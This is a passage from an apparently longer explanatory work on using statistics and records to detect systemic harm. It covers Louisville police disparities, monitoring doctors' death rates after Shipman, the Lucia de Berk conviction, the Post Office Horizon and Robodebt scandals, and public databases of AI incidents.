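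Choosing the right comparison can be difficult when a number is too high, as the investigation of police in Louisville, Kentucky, shows. The Justice Department began the investigation in 2021, a year after officers shot and killed Breonna Taylor in her home, and published its findings in March 2023. Kristen Clarke, who then headed the department's Civil Rights Division, said in *Assistant Attorney General Kristen Clarke Delivers Remarks* that police cited Black drivers for a single broken headlight at almost double the rate for white drivers.

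To interpret that ratio, a reader needs to know how many drivers of each race had a broken headlight where police could see it. Suppose a city has 1,000 Black drivers and 1,000 white drivers with broken headlights. Police stop and cite a fifth of these drivers in the north, which they patrol heavily, and a twentieth in the south. If 800 of the Black drivers and 200 of the white drivers live in the north, officers will cite 170 Black drivers and 80 white drivers. Black drivers are then more than twice as likely to be cited, although officers treat both groups identically within each district. The harm could still be systemic, since somebody decided where to patrol and may have had no good reason, but retraining officers to ignore race would not reduce it.

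In 2006, Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway proposed a test for racial bias in traffic stops. It compares stops made at the same time of day in seasons when it is light and seasons when it is dark. Officers find it harder to see a driver's race in the dark, so if the share of Black drivers among those stopped falls after dark, officers were probably taking race into account. The test doesn't require an estimate of who is on the road, but it can't detect discrimination in where police patrol.

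On 21 May 2025 the US Department of Justice, by then under President Trump, announced that it would drop its lawsuits against Louisville and Minneapolis and retract its findings about their police forces and six others. It accused its previous leadership of "wrongly equating statistical disparities with intentional discrimination" and of using flawed methods and incomplete data. *Justice department civil rights division loses 70% of lawyers under Trump* (2025) reports that Harmeet Dhillon, the new head of the Civil Rights Division, had said in April that she didn't want staff to "persecute police departments based on statistical evidence".

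The complaint about intent repeats Powell's argument and is right in general, but it does not fit the Louisville lawsuit well. The department's lawyers had already disclaimed intent, according to a footnote in the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Opinion & Order Setting a Hearing* (2024). Their claim of racial discrimination rested on *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice burdens one group more than another, whatever its purpose. The judge, Benjamin Beaton, noted that no higher court had decided whether that theory applied to policing under the law in question. The complaint applies better to Clarke's speech, because she also said that officers were "selectively targeting" Black residents, which suggests a purpose.

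The complaint about methods is much harder to assess, because the department has never let outsiders examine them. Its announcement gave no example of a faulty calculation. In his *Order Granting the United States' Motion to Dismiss*, Beaton recalled asking how the department had measured racial disparities and how many times officers had shot civilians without justification. The department's lawyers refused to answer under President Biden, and their successors did not supply the information either. The city did not have the data or the methodology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. Louisville Metro/Jefferson County Government*. Beaton added that without a baseline count of violations, nobody could later tell whether reform had worked.

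In its *Unopposed Motion to Dismiss and to Hold Proceedings in Abeyance* (2025), the US Department of Justice conceded that it had "not yet presented sufficient evidence" of a pattern. This referred to the little its lawyers had shown the court and doesn't establish what its investigators had found in two years of work. Beaton dismissed the case on 31 December 2025 without a trial.

Critics of the withdrawal mostly defended the investigations as a whole and did not discuss particular figures. Senator Cory Booker, in *Booker Statement on Trump's Efforts to Undermine Police Accountability*, said that impartial investigators had systematically reviewed evidence and documents. Former staff of the Civil Rights Division, in a letter published by the network Justice Connection (2025), said Dhillon had disregarded extensive evidence of wrongdoing. Much of that evidence was not statistical. The local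 broadcaster WDRB counted 63 incidents in an appendix to the Louisville report, and the findings covered police dogs, neck restraints and invalid search warrants. An error in the citation figures would not affect these findings. But 63 incidents over several years can't show how often officers behaved this way without a count of the arrests and searches that were done properly.

City officials disagreed about the retraction. A lawyer for Louisville told Beaton in May 2025 that the city accepted the 2023 findings, although it had earlier disputed the pattern in court. Some Phoenix politicians called the retraction a vindication, according to The Marshall Project's *As Trump Abandons Police Reforms, These Local Officials Vow to Press On* (2025). Minneapolis is still bound by a separate agreement with Minnesota's human rights department, which found a pattern of racial discrimination in its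 own investigation in 2022. For outsiders who can't inspect the federal calculations, a second investigation with a similar result is better evidence than either administration's assurances.

The Clearinghouse lists an inadequate response to sexual assault and domestic violence among the problems that the Justice Department documented in Louisville in 2023. The proposed decree would have rewritten the rules for investigating sexual assaults, including those committed by officers. But Beaton noted that the investigators had found no reasonable cause to believe that the force's practices resulted in gender bias, and that the lawsuit did not allege any. Both accounts can be true, because a force that investigates rape badly may investigate other crimes just as badly. To show bias, the department would have needed a comparison, such as how often detectives interviewed witnesses in rape cases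 and in other serious assaults.

### Counting deaths as they happen

Nobody analysed the eleven years of juror lists until Partida needed them. When the harm is death, investigators want to find the pattern sooner. Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, killed his patients with injections of diamorphine and certified that they had died naturally. A public inquiry concluded in 2002 that he had murdered 215 people, 171 of them women, between 1975 and 1998. Many were elderly, so each death seemed unremarkable on its own.

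The GP Harold Shipman could lie about why his patients had died, but their deaths still appeared in official records. In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a doctor at a neighbouring practice, told the coroner that too many of his patients were dying. Police made some inquiries and found no reason to continue, and Shipman killed three more people before his arrest that September.

A simple safeguard is a control chart, which plots each doctor's deaths with limits for how far they should vary. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons*, a paper in *The Lancet* that uses Shipman as a case study, distinguishes common-cause variation, the ordinary scatter that every practice shows, from special-cause variation, a result so far outside that scatter that somebody should look for a specific reason. An annual chart is slow to reveal a problem when each year brings only a few extra deaths. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner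 (2011) recommend cumulative monitoring for rare events, so that evidence carries over from one year to the next.

Someone who tests a doctor's running total of deaths every month will eventually mistake a run of bad luck for a real problem, even if the doctor's patients die at an ordinary rate. A *sequential test* keeps repeated checking from raising the rate of these false alarms by requiring stronger evidence than a single test would. Later researchers have adapted the idea to complaints.

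To test whether a doctor's patients are dying at twice the expected rate, an analyst compares two explanations. Let O be the number of deaths so far and E the number expected, given the patients' ages and sex. If deaths occur independently, the observed number is 2^O × e^(−E) times as probable under doubled mortality as under ordinary mortality. The logarithm of this ratio is easier to use:

score = O × ln 2 − E

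Each observed death adds about 0.69 to the score, and each expected death subtracts 1. The score therefore drifts downwards for a doctor whose patients die at the expected rate and upwards for one whose patients die at twice that rate.

The analyst then sets two error rates. For a 1 per cent chance of flagging an ordinary doctor and a 1 per cent chance of clearing one whose mortality has doubled, the upper threshold is ln(0.99 / 0.01), or 4.6. Twenty deaths against 9 expected give a score of 20 × 0.693 − 9 = 4.86, which crosses the threshold. With 19 deaths the score would be 4.17, and monitoring would continue. An analyst who looked only once, when 9 deaths were expected, would need 18 deaths to reject ordinary mortality at the 1 per cent level. The sequential test requires two more because it lets the analyst look at any time.

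Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied the method to Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. They found that the same formula could have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the source of the data and on which doctors they used to set the expected rate. By the start of 1997, Shipman had killed about 160 people.

The same paper tested the method on children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where too many babies died in the 1980s and early 1990s. The method could have raised the alarm there after surgeons published the 1991 national register of heart operations. People inside the hospital knew about the deaths, but until the register appeared nobody had a good figure for how many to expect. The third group in the study, a London team that performed heart surgery on adults, did not differ significantly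 from expected performance.

National monitoring would also flag many innocent doctors. In a country with 25,000 family doctors, a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent doctors would produce about 250 false alarms. If one doctor is a murderer and the test catches him, he will be one of about 251 people flagged. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but delay the murderer's detection. Cutting the error rate to 1 in 10,000 would leave only two or three false alarms, but would require doubling the threshold to about 9.2.

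Even these figures assume that the expected number of deaths is right for every doctor. In *The Art of Statistics* (2019), David Spiegelhalter describes a test of such a system on real data, in which statisticians immediately found a doctor whose patients had higher mortality than Shipman's. He worked in a south-coast town with many retirement homes and helped dying patients stay at home instead of going to hospital, so publishing his name would have punished him for good care. The expected number of deaths accounted for his patients' age and sex but not for how frail they were.

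An alarm is therefore a reason to check the records quietly for a pattern that ordinary explanations would not produce. Shipman's patients tended to die in the early afternoon, when he made his home visits, while patients of other local doctors died at all hours. Having many frail patients would explain a high death rate, but not why the deaths were concentrated in the early afternoon.

### Mesh, valproate and Primodos

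Every death is recorded on a certificate, which makes deaths easier to count than pain, incontinence or a child's learning difficulties. Doctors can also explain away individual cases of these harms. In July 2020 a British government review chaired by Julia Cumberlege, a former health minister, published *First Do No Harm*. It examined pelvic mesh, a net that surgeons implant to treat incontinence and prolapse; sodium valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm a foetus; and Primodos, a hormone tablet that doctors used as a pregnancy test from the late 1950s until 1978. The review heard from more than 700 people.

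Women with mesh described pain so severe that some could no longer work, walk far or have sex. Many said that doctors had blamed it on the menopause, normal recovery or their state of mind. Any of these explanations could have been true of a particular patient, since pelvic pain is common in middle-aged women who have never had mesh. A surgeon who saw one such patient a year had little reason to suspect the implant, especially if others had gone to different hospitals. Women often learned that others had the same problem only when they found a campaign group. The review described the healthcare system as disjointed, siloed, unresponsive and defensive.

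Cumberlege's team could not say how many women had received mesh or how many it had harmed, because nobody had kept a complete register. Routine hospital records fill part of the gap. NHS hospitals in England recorded about 100,000 women receiving mesh for incontinence between 2008 and 2017. Kim Keltie and colleagues used hospital records to follow 92,246 first operations and reported in 2017 that 9.8 per cent had led to a recorded complication within five years.

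The complication rate has a proper denominator, but its numerator includes only problems that hospitals treated and coded. If a family doctor told a woman that her pain was the menopause and did not refer her, she counts as a success. Such dismissals kept women from treatment and lowered the complication rate, which could then reassure other doctors. Records of private operations and of operations before 2008 are also missing. The review recommended a database that would record every implant at the time of surgery, linked to registers in which patients report their own outcomes.

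Valproate shows what a register can add. British doctors knew by the 1980s that it could cause birth defects, but a paediatrician treating a disabled child might not know what the mother had taken for her epilepsy. In 1996 neurologists set up a register that enrolled pregnant women with epilepsy before anyone knew how their babies would be. Its results, published by James Morrow and colleagues in 2006, included these rates of major malformations:

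| Treatment during pregnancy | Babies with major malformations |
|---|---|
| Valproate alone | 6.2% |
| Lamotrigine alone | 3.2% |
| Carbamazepine alone | 2.2% |
| No epilepsy drug | 3.5% |

The last row helps separate the effect of valproate from any harm caused by epilepsy itself. Women with untreated epilepsy had a much lower rate than women taking valproate, which suggests the drug was the cause. They probably had milder epilepsy, so the comparison isn't perfect, but women taking the two other drugs also had lower rates. Later estimates for valproate are higher, at about one baby in ten. In addition, 30 to 40 per cent of exposed children may have developmental disorders, which a register of newborns can't detect. In 2020 the review found that doctors were still prescribing valproate to some women without making sure they knew the risk.

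There was no register for Primodos, but researchers could still obtain an expected rate by questioning mothers of healthy babies. In 1967 the paediatrician Isobel Gal and colleagues asked 100 mothers of babies with spina bifida or related defects, and 100 mothers of healthy babies, whether they had taken a hormonal pregnancy test. Nineteen mothers in the first group said they had, compared with four in the second. This design works without national figures on how many women took the test. Its weakness is that a mother looking for the cause of her baby's disability may remember a tablet that another mother has forgotten.

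Whether Primodos caused birth defects remains in dispute. A government-appointed expert group concluded in 2017 that the evidence didn't support a causal link, and in 2023 the High Court stopped a claim by affected families, partly because it saw no new evidence on causation. Cumberlege's review, without trying to settle the question, concluded that the tests should have been withdrawn in 1967, when there was already reason to suspect them and there were other ways to detect pregnancy. Regulators often have to make such decisions, and they don't need proof of a pattern to withdraw a product that has little benefit. But better records from the 1960s might have spared the families a half-century dispute.

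### The nurse who seemed always to be there

The same reasoning that could have caught Shipman helped to convict an innocent nurse, Lucia de Berk. In September 2001 a baby died unexpectedly at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. Colleagues had noticed that de Berk seemed to be present at many deaths and emergencies, and the hospital went to the police. A court convicted her in 2003, and in 2004 an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders. The authorities suspended her life sentence and released her in April 2008, the Supreme Court reopened the case that October, and another court acquitted her in April 2010.

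The statistical case against De Berk began with shift records from her ward at the children's hospital. She had worked 142 of the 1,029 shifts, and all eight suspicious incidents had occurred during them. If incidents fell on shifts at random, the chance of this was about one in nine million. Henk Elffers, the statistician who advised the court, multiplied that chance by 27, the number of nurses, because any of them might have come under suspicion. That gave about one in 335,000. He then made similar calculations for two wards at another hospital where she had worked, with unremarkable results of about one in 73 and one in 14. He multiplied all three figures to get one in 342 million.

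Multiplying the three figures was a mistake. Each is the probability of a result at least as striking as the one observed, and multiplying enough such probabilities makes anyone look guilty. Suppose a nurse works on 20 wards and has average results on each, with a probability of one half. The product is about one in a million. Ronald Fisher published a correct way of combining such probabilities in the 1930s. Applied to Elffers's three figures, it gives about one in 1.6 million, some 200 times the probability the court heard.

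Even the figure of one in 1.6 million depends on an unreliable table of incidents and shifts. Once de Berk was under suspicion, staff searched the records for incidents, knowing which shifts she had worked. Doctors reclassified deaths they had originally considered natural. Nobody searched the other nurses' shifts with the same care, and some incidents in the table had been recorded at the wrong time.

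Suppose, as an invented example, that 58 babies on the ward had ambiguous emergencies, spread evenly over all the shifts. De Berk worked 14 per cent of the shifts, so about eight of the emergencies would have happened while she was working. If staff reviewed only those eight and called them suspicious, they would produce the same table that the court saw, with all eight incidents on her shifts, even if there had been no crime. The real selection was less extreme, but it worked in the same direction.

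The total number of deaths on the ward, which nobody could adjust, was evidence against de Berk's guilt. Six children died there in the three years when she worked on the ward, compared with seven in the three years before she arrived. If she had been murdering patients, deaths should have risen. The comparison doesn't prove her innocence, because a few killings could go unnoticed in such small numbers or be offset by improvements in care. But applying the Shipman test to all deaths on the ward would have revealed nothing to investigate.

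Elffers's model also assumed that every nurse was equally likely to encounter an incident on any shift. But incidents cluster when a ward has several very sick patients, and nurses differ in how many shifts they work in a row, which patients they get and how readily they call a doctor. After correcting errors in the data and allowing for such differences, Richard Gill and his colleagues estimated that about one innocent nurse in 25 could have a record like de Berk's.

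Finally, one in 342 million was meant to be the chance of such a record if she was innocent, but many people read it as the chance that she was innocent. Very few nurses murder their patients, so even a record that is rare among innocent nurses may belong to an innocent one, just as most of the 251 doctors flagged in the earlier example had done nothing wrong.

The appeal judges said in 2004 that they had not relied on the probability. They began with a baby who they believed had died of digoxin, a heart drug, and accepted weaker evidence for the other deaths because de Berk had been present at those too. The reasoning resembles that in *Velásquez Rodríguez*, where an established practice of disappearances helped to prove a further case. But the Honduran practice was established from more than a hundred other disappearances, whereas the case against de Berk depended largely on one alleged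 poisoning. Later experts concluded that the baby had probably died naturally, which left very little to support the other cases.

The Royal Statistical Society drew on this case and similar ones in *Healthcare Serial Killer or Coincidence?* (2022), a report on investigations of suspected medical murder. It recommends that investigators consult independent statisticians early and consider every plausible explanation for a cluster, including sicker patients, staff shortages and the suspect's working hours. It also recommends that they define a suspicious incident in advance and search for such incidents in all shifts, not only the suspect's, and that the people who classify each death not know who was on duty. The report advises courts to ask how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect is guilty than if they are innocent, not only how improbable it is if they are innocent.

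Hiding the suspect's identity from reviewers is difficult because a patient's notes contain the initials and handwriting of the nurses who wrote them. Somebody has to remove these before the reviewers see the file, and in a small hospital everyone may already know whom the police suspect. Investigators can bring in doctors from another region, but they will still need a complete list of deaths and emergencies on the ward. If the hospital starts compiling that list after it has a suspect, it will find it difficult to keep its suspicion of her from influencing which events it counts as emergencies.

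## Internal records of organisations that treated each complaint as isolated

The organisation that runs a computer system usually holds the best evidence of faults in it. Its staff log errors, answer complaints and take legal advice, and outsiders rarely see the records. The British Post Office and the Australian government both held such evidence about automated systems that led them to demand money from people who didn't owe it. For years, both dealt with the resulting disputes one person at a time.

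### How a software fault became a debt

In 2000 the Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system in all its branches. ICL, a company that Fujitsu later absorbed, designed and ran it. Most users were sub-postmasters, who ran local branches under contract. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), the High Court judge Peter Fraser describes how Horizon balanced a branch's books. It started with the cash and stock in the branch, recorded every sale and delivery for four or five weeks, and calculated what should be there at the end. If the sub-postmaster counted less, the branch had a shortfall, and the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to pay it.

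In July 2017, a software fault created an apparent shortfall at a branch. A customer paid £100 into a Drop and Go account, a prepaid account for posting parcels, and the transaction went through twice. The customer received £100 of credit, but the branch's accounts showed £200, so the till appeared to be £100 short although no money was missing.

A software bug could leave the same gap in a branch's accounts as a clerk who entered a payment twice by mistake. The IT experts on both sides of the case later agreed that many bugs can have the same effects as a user's error. An auditor who examined only one branch's accounts often had no way to tell which had caused the gap.

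Some sub-postmasters paid the shortfalls from their savings, and others were prosecuted, mostly by the Post Office itself. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* (2025) puts the number of people prosecuted at about 1,000, of whom only 50 to 60 escaped conviction.

Until April 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that rule just as Horizon was reaching the branches, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The presumption saves prosecutors from having to prove that a machine was working when there is no reason to doubt it. But a sub-postmaster could rebut it only with technical records that Fujitsu held.

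The Post Office took a similar position when sub-postmasters sued it. Its written defence argued that if the claimants thought Horizon had caused any of their shortfalls, "it is for them to make that distinct allegation and seek to prove it" (in Fraser's judgment, copy on the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry website, 2026).

### What the error logs recorded

Fujitsu's support staff kept two kinds of record. A PEAK described a reported incident, and the Known Error Log described problems that staff had already identified and how to deal with them. The Post Office told the court that, as far as it knew, nothing in the log could affect the accuracy of a branch's accounts.

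The entries contradicted this. In February 2006 Anne Chambers, who worked in Fujitsu's support team, wrote that one problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Another entry reads "this appears to be a genuine loss". In some cases Fujitsu staff attributed the problem to the user even though an engineer or a Post Office auditor had seen what happened and ruled out user error. Fraser rejected a Fujitsu manager's summary of the codes staff had used to close cases, because those codes classed some software faults as human mistakes.

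Many sub-postmasters later said that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having their problem. Fujitsu staff referred to known bugs in their records without telling the sub-postmaster concerned, and sometimes debated whether to tell the Post Office. In *Post Office Group Litigation*, an earlier judgment, Fraser considered the case of a Mrs Stubbs, whose MP had been promised a full investigation. Neither she nor the MP ever saw a result. As far as Fraser could tell, the investigation had consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

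Some people inside the Post Office recognised the problem. In November 2015 Angela van den Bogerd, a senior manager, listed a "failure to be open and honest when issues arise" among the organisation's lessons learned, and gave Horizon's introduction as an example.

### Separating the system from the individual claims

More than 500 sub-postmasters sued together. Trying every claim in full would have taken several years, so Fraser first tried 15 general questions about the software, which both sides had agreed on and called the Horizon Issues. The first question was whether bugs could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office tried to narrow this to whether bugs had actually caused shortfalls in the claimants' own accounts.

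Fraser refused, and asked first whether the bugs existed and then whether they could cause shortfalls in branches generally. He left what had happened in each claimant's branch for later trials. This order helped the sub-postmasters because each of them had seen only a tiny part of the system. To answer the general questions, he could use Fujitsu's records from every branch, including records of incidents that involved no claimant.

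The sub-postmasters' IT expert, Jason Coyne, and the Post Office's, Robert Worden, jointly listed 29 possible bugs. By the end of the trial the Post Office accepted that 21 were bugs, about ten times as many as it had admitted before, though it still disputed their effects. Worden agreed there was strong evidence that at least 12 had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts.

*Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, an appendix by Fraser (2019), gives the years in which each problem occurred. He found that the Callendar Square bug, which Fujitsu named after the place where it first identified the fault, had effects from 2000 to 2010, and that the Dalmellington bug lasted from 2010 to 2015. At least five of the listed problems did not affect branch accounts, including a banking error that probably came from equipment or lines provided by the telephone company BT.

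The judge concluded in December 2019 that from 2000 to 2017 there was a material risk that Horizon had caused a branch's shortfall, though he considered the version introduced in 2017 far more robust. His conclusions did not depend on a complete set of logs. Fujitsu had wrongly said that it no longer had earlier versions of the Known Error Log entries, and about 5,000 of them emerged only after the trial.

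The parties settled for £58 million that month, so no court went on to decide which claimants' shortfalls the software had caused. Parliament also dealt with the convictions as a group in 2024, when it quashed hundreds of them by statute and accepted that this might clear some people who had stolen money.

### A rare fault can explain many shortfalls

The Post Office also relied on Worden's calculation that bugs had very little total effect on the more than three million sets of monthly branch accounts Horizon had produced. Its barrister suggested that a sub-postmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to have a bug cause a loss in the branch accounts. Fraser rejected the calculation, partly because its assumptions were unfavourable to the sub-postmasters.

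Even a correct calculation of this kind would not have shown who was responsible for a shortfall. Suppose, using invented rates, that bugs created a false shortfall in one of every 1,000 monthly accounts, and that theft and human error created a real but unexplained shortfall in two of every 1,000. Three million accounts would then contain 3,000 false shortfalls and 6,000 real ones. Horizon's figures would be correct for 99.9 per cent of the accounts, but bugs would have caused a third of the unexplained shortfalls, and a court trying someone over a shortfall needs to know that second figure.

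The claimants argued in their written case that even the small chance of error the Post Office admitted would probably produce the problems they described. The Post Office's mistake was similar to that of the people who misread the probability in Lucia de Berk's trial.

Nobody could calculate what share of sub-postmasters' complaints were justified. When the Post Office found an error in a branch's accounts, it issued a *transaction correction*. In many years it issued more than 100,000, but it kept no figures on how often sub-postmasters disputed one successfully. Fujitsu had no central count of the bugs that sub-postmasters' reports had uncovered, or of how its investigations had ended.

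The one available figure covered transactions with the bank Santander. The judge, Fraser, read it as showing that 23 per cent of the corrections that sub-postmasters disputed were wrong. Worden thought the process had worked well, but Fraser thought it should have been right more than 90 per cent of the time. Neither could say anything about the corrections that sub-postmasters had accepted without dispute.

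Lottery terminals ran on a separate computer system, and for years their sales did not transfer to Horizon automatically. Corrections for lottery sales were worth £22.8 million in 2007, £11.3 million in 2010 and £4.5 million in 2011. In 2012, when the Post Office automated the transfer, corrections fell below £1 million. Fraser took this as evidence that the software had lacked a necessary function and that careless sub-postmasters were not to blame. The figures support him only in part, because the total had already fallen by 80 per cent before 2012. Unless the automation began earlier than the judgment suggests, something else was also reducing the errors.

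### What the inquiry has published

Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report, on the human harm and the compensation schemes, in July 2025. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes victims ranging from people held liable for small sums to people wrongly imprisoned. At least 13 people are thought to have killed themselves as a result of the scandal, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*. At least 59 others contemplated suicide, and ten of them attempted it. These figures are minimums because the inquiry could count only the cases it heard about.

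Williams also previewed his findings on responsibility, writing that Fujitsu employees had known about the bugs and that Post Office managers should have known, but that they had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". A later volume is to examine who was at fault. In July 2026 the inquiry's homepage still featured the first volume most prominently.

The criminal investigation is also slow. By May 2026 police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest and aimed to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. At the end of November they were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

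Cases brought by other prosecutors are still under review. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters over benefit fraud with the Post Office's support (Computer Weekly, *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews*, 2026). Some may have had nothing to do with Horizon, but a review limited to the Post Office's own prosecutions would not have shown which.

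### Robodebt and the averaged income

Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a budget measure in 2015, when the government hoped to recover about 1.5 billion dollars in overpaid benefits. Centrelink, the welfare agency, compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no further details, the system divided the annual figure evenly across the year's fortnights.

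Suppose a woman earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, when she earns nothing. Averaging her 13,000 dollars over the whole year treats her as earning 500 dollars every fortnight.

For example, a simplified benefit might pay 500 dollars a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. During her 13 fortnights without income, she was entitled to the full 500 dollars. With an income of 500 dollars a fortnight, she would have been entitled to only 300. The system would therefore calculate an overpayment of 200 dollars a fortnight and demand 2,600 dollars, although she had reported her income correctly.

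Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight, so the false debts fell on people with uneven earnings, such as casual workers and students. Australian law required Centrelink to calculate entitlement from a person's income in each fortnight. An annual average couldn't establish that income, so it didn't prove a debt even when the debt was correct.

Centrelink tried to collect unlawful debts from almost 500,000 people, and its letters left recipients to find the error. A widow quoted in SBS's *Отчет Королевской комиссии по схеме Robodebt*, a Russian-language news report, received a demand for 3,000 dollars and a request to check her income details. She tried to get help from a legal centre, gave up because of the waiting list, and borrowed money to pay.

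### Tribunal losses that nobody could read

Some people appealed and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an averaged income could not prove a debt. He ruled the same way several more times. The tribunal's first tier heard welfare cases in private and did not publish its decisions. Each ruling settled one person's debt and did not bind Centrelink in other cases.

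An appeal to the second tier would have produced a published decision, but the people who had won had no reason to appeal, and the government chose not to. It could accept each defeat, cancel or recalculate that person's debt, and keep using averages for everybody else. A welfare lawyer preparing a new case could not look up the earlier rulings, and recipients who got a letter could not know that others had already won against the same argument.

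In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the Federal Court ruled that a debt based on income averaging was unlawful. By then Centrelink had obtained her actual pay details and reduced her debt to almost nothing. If she had accepted the correction and dropped the case, there would have been no public ruling.

The Royal Commission into Robodebt reported in July 2023. The Mandarin's *Government’s ‘anti-welfare’ robodebt scheme rooted in wicked issues over frank advice* repeats its verdict that the scheme was a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal. The commission found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year still stated that no change in the law was necessary. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice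 that the method was unlawful, but the department never had it finalised.

Ministers and officials gave various explanations. Centrelink had used averaging for years before Robodebt, though with more checks by staff, and recipients could always submit payslips. Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, said his department had assured him that the scheme needed no new legislation. He rejected the commission's finding that he had allowed cabinet to be misled.

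A second investigation, by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, reported in March 2026 after hearing 39 witnesses in private about six people referred by the Royal Commission. *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece in Independent Australia, objects to the secrecy and complains that the commission's report all but exonerated Morrison and the senior official Kathryn Campbell.

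Outsiders still struggle to find out when a government decision comes from a shared rule. The Australian information commissioner's office reviewed 23 agencies that are allowed to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

### Why nobody put the cases together

Both organisations divided their disputes among several offices. A sub-postmaster might call the helpline about a shortfall, argue with an accounts team in Chesterfield, and later face the Post Office's investigators, while Fujitsu examined the software. In Australia the Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law behind it. In neither case does any office seem to have had the job of comparing complaints to see whether they had a common cause.

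In July 2016 Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive, read a blog post about the Dalmellington bug and requested a report on each of its points. A colleague called for an urgent review, but later that day told the same people to stand down. The emails that would explain why are heavily redacted. No Post Office witness explained the decision at the trial, and the judge, Mr Justice Fraser, could think of no justifiable reason for it.

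Confidential settlements hid some of the strongest cases. In 2004 the Post Office settled with Julie Wolstenholme, who had run a branch in Lancashire, after an expert, Jason Coyne, reported that her Horizon equipment had been defective. Coyne gave evidence for the sub-postmasters 15 years later. Martin Griffiths killed himself in 2013 after the Post Office falsely accused him of stealing £100,000. According to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*, the inquiry heard that the Post Office paid his widow compensation in instalments and got her to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some claimants want privacy, and a quick settlement can spare them years in court, but the next person with the same problem has to start without their evidence.

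Putting the burden of proof on the complainant also distorted the records. Someone who paid a false debt because they could not disprove it looked the same in the accounts as someone who had owed the money. Sub-postmasters who pleaded guilty to avoid prison looked like thieves. An official checking whether the system worked would have found thousands of people paying and few successful complaints, and could have concluded in good faith that errors were rare.

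### Reading the documents afterwards

The Post Office apologised unreservedly in 2025. It had previously argued that every large computer system has bugs and that it had procedures to find and correct them. It also depended on Fujitsu for technical information, some of which was wrong. Vennells told the inquiry that she had been "too trusting" and had no sense of a conspiracy, according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*.

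These explanations deserve some weight, because internal documents look different once the reader knows the cause. Every large system produces an error log, and the log contains nothing but problems. A reader who already knows that Horizon was faulty will notice Chambers's remark from 2006. Her colleagues would have seen it among thousands of other entries, many of them trivial. People who search an AI developer's logs after an incident have the same advantage of hindsight over the staff at the time.

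Short quotations can mislead too. In July 2016 the Post Office's board approved a strategy that described its IT as "not fit for purpose, expensive and difficult to change". This could be an admission about Horizon's accounts, but it could equally describe old equipment and bad contracts. Fraser sensibly reached his conclusions from the other evidence first, and only then checked whether documents like this one contradicted them. He also made no finding about who at the Post Office had known what, or when.

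Criticism of how officials handled the Australian legal advice is harder to dismiss as hindsight, because the lawyers addressed the exact question before the scheme began. Officials did not have a single clear answer, though, because another internal advice in 2017 accepted averaging as a last resort when no better information was available. Since the method was used on hundreds of thousands of people, the conflicting advice was a good reason to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions. The government did so in 2019, and he advised that averaging alone could not support the debts.

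## Public databases and legal reports of AI incidents

The sub-postmasters obtained Fujitsu's error logs only after years of litigation. People who study failures of artificial intelligence (AI) rarely see a company's logs, so they rely on public databases built mostly from news reports. A few governments have also begun to require AI companies to report failures. The databases and the laws all cover *AI incidents*, events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, but they differ on which events count.

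### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts news articles, court filings and other public documents from anyone. An editor decides whether each one alleges that an AI system was involved in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The allegation does not have to be proven. The editor then adds the report to the existing entry for that event, or creates an entry if there isn't one. Editors use a separate category, "issues", for dangers that have not yet led to an event.

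*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. One news headline in the entry refers to 54 workers who needed treatment, and another to 24 who went to hospital. Merging the two reports avoids counting the accident twice, but the number of people hurt remains unclear.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated database called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It searches news sites, groups articles about the same event, and labels each event by type of harm, severity, location and who was affected. The OECD defines an incident as harm that has happened and calls potential harm a "hazard". The AIID lists Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an incident, but the OECD would presumably call this a hazard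 if nobody was hurt.

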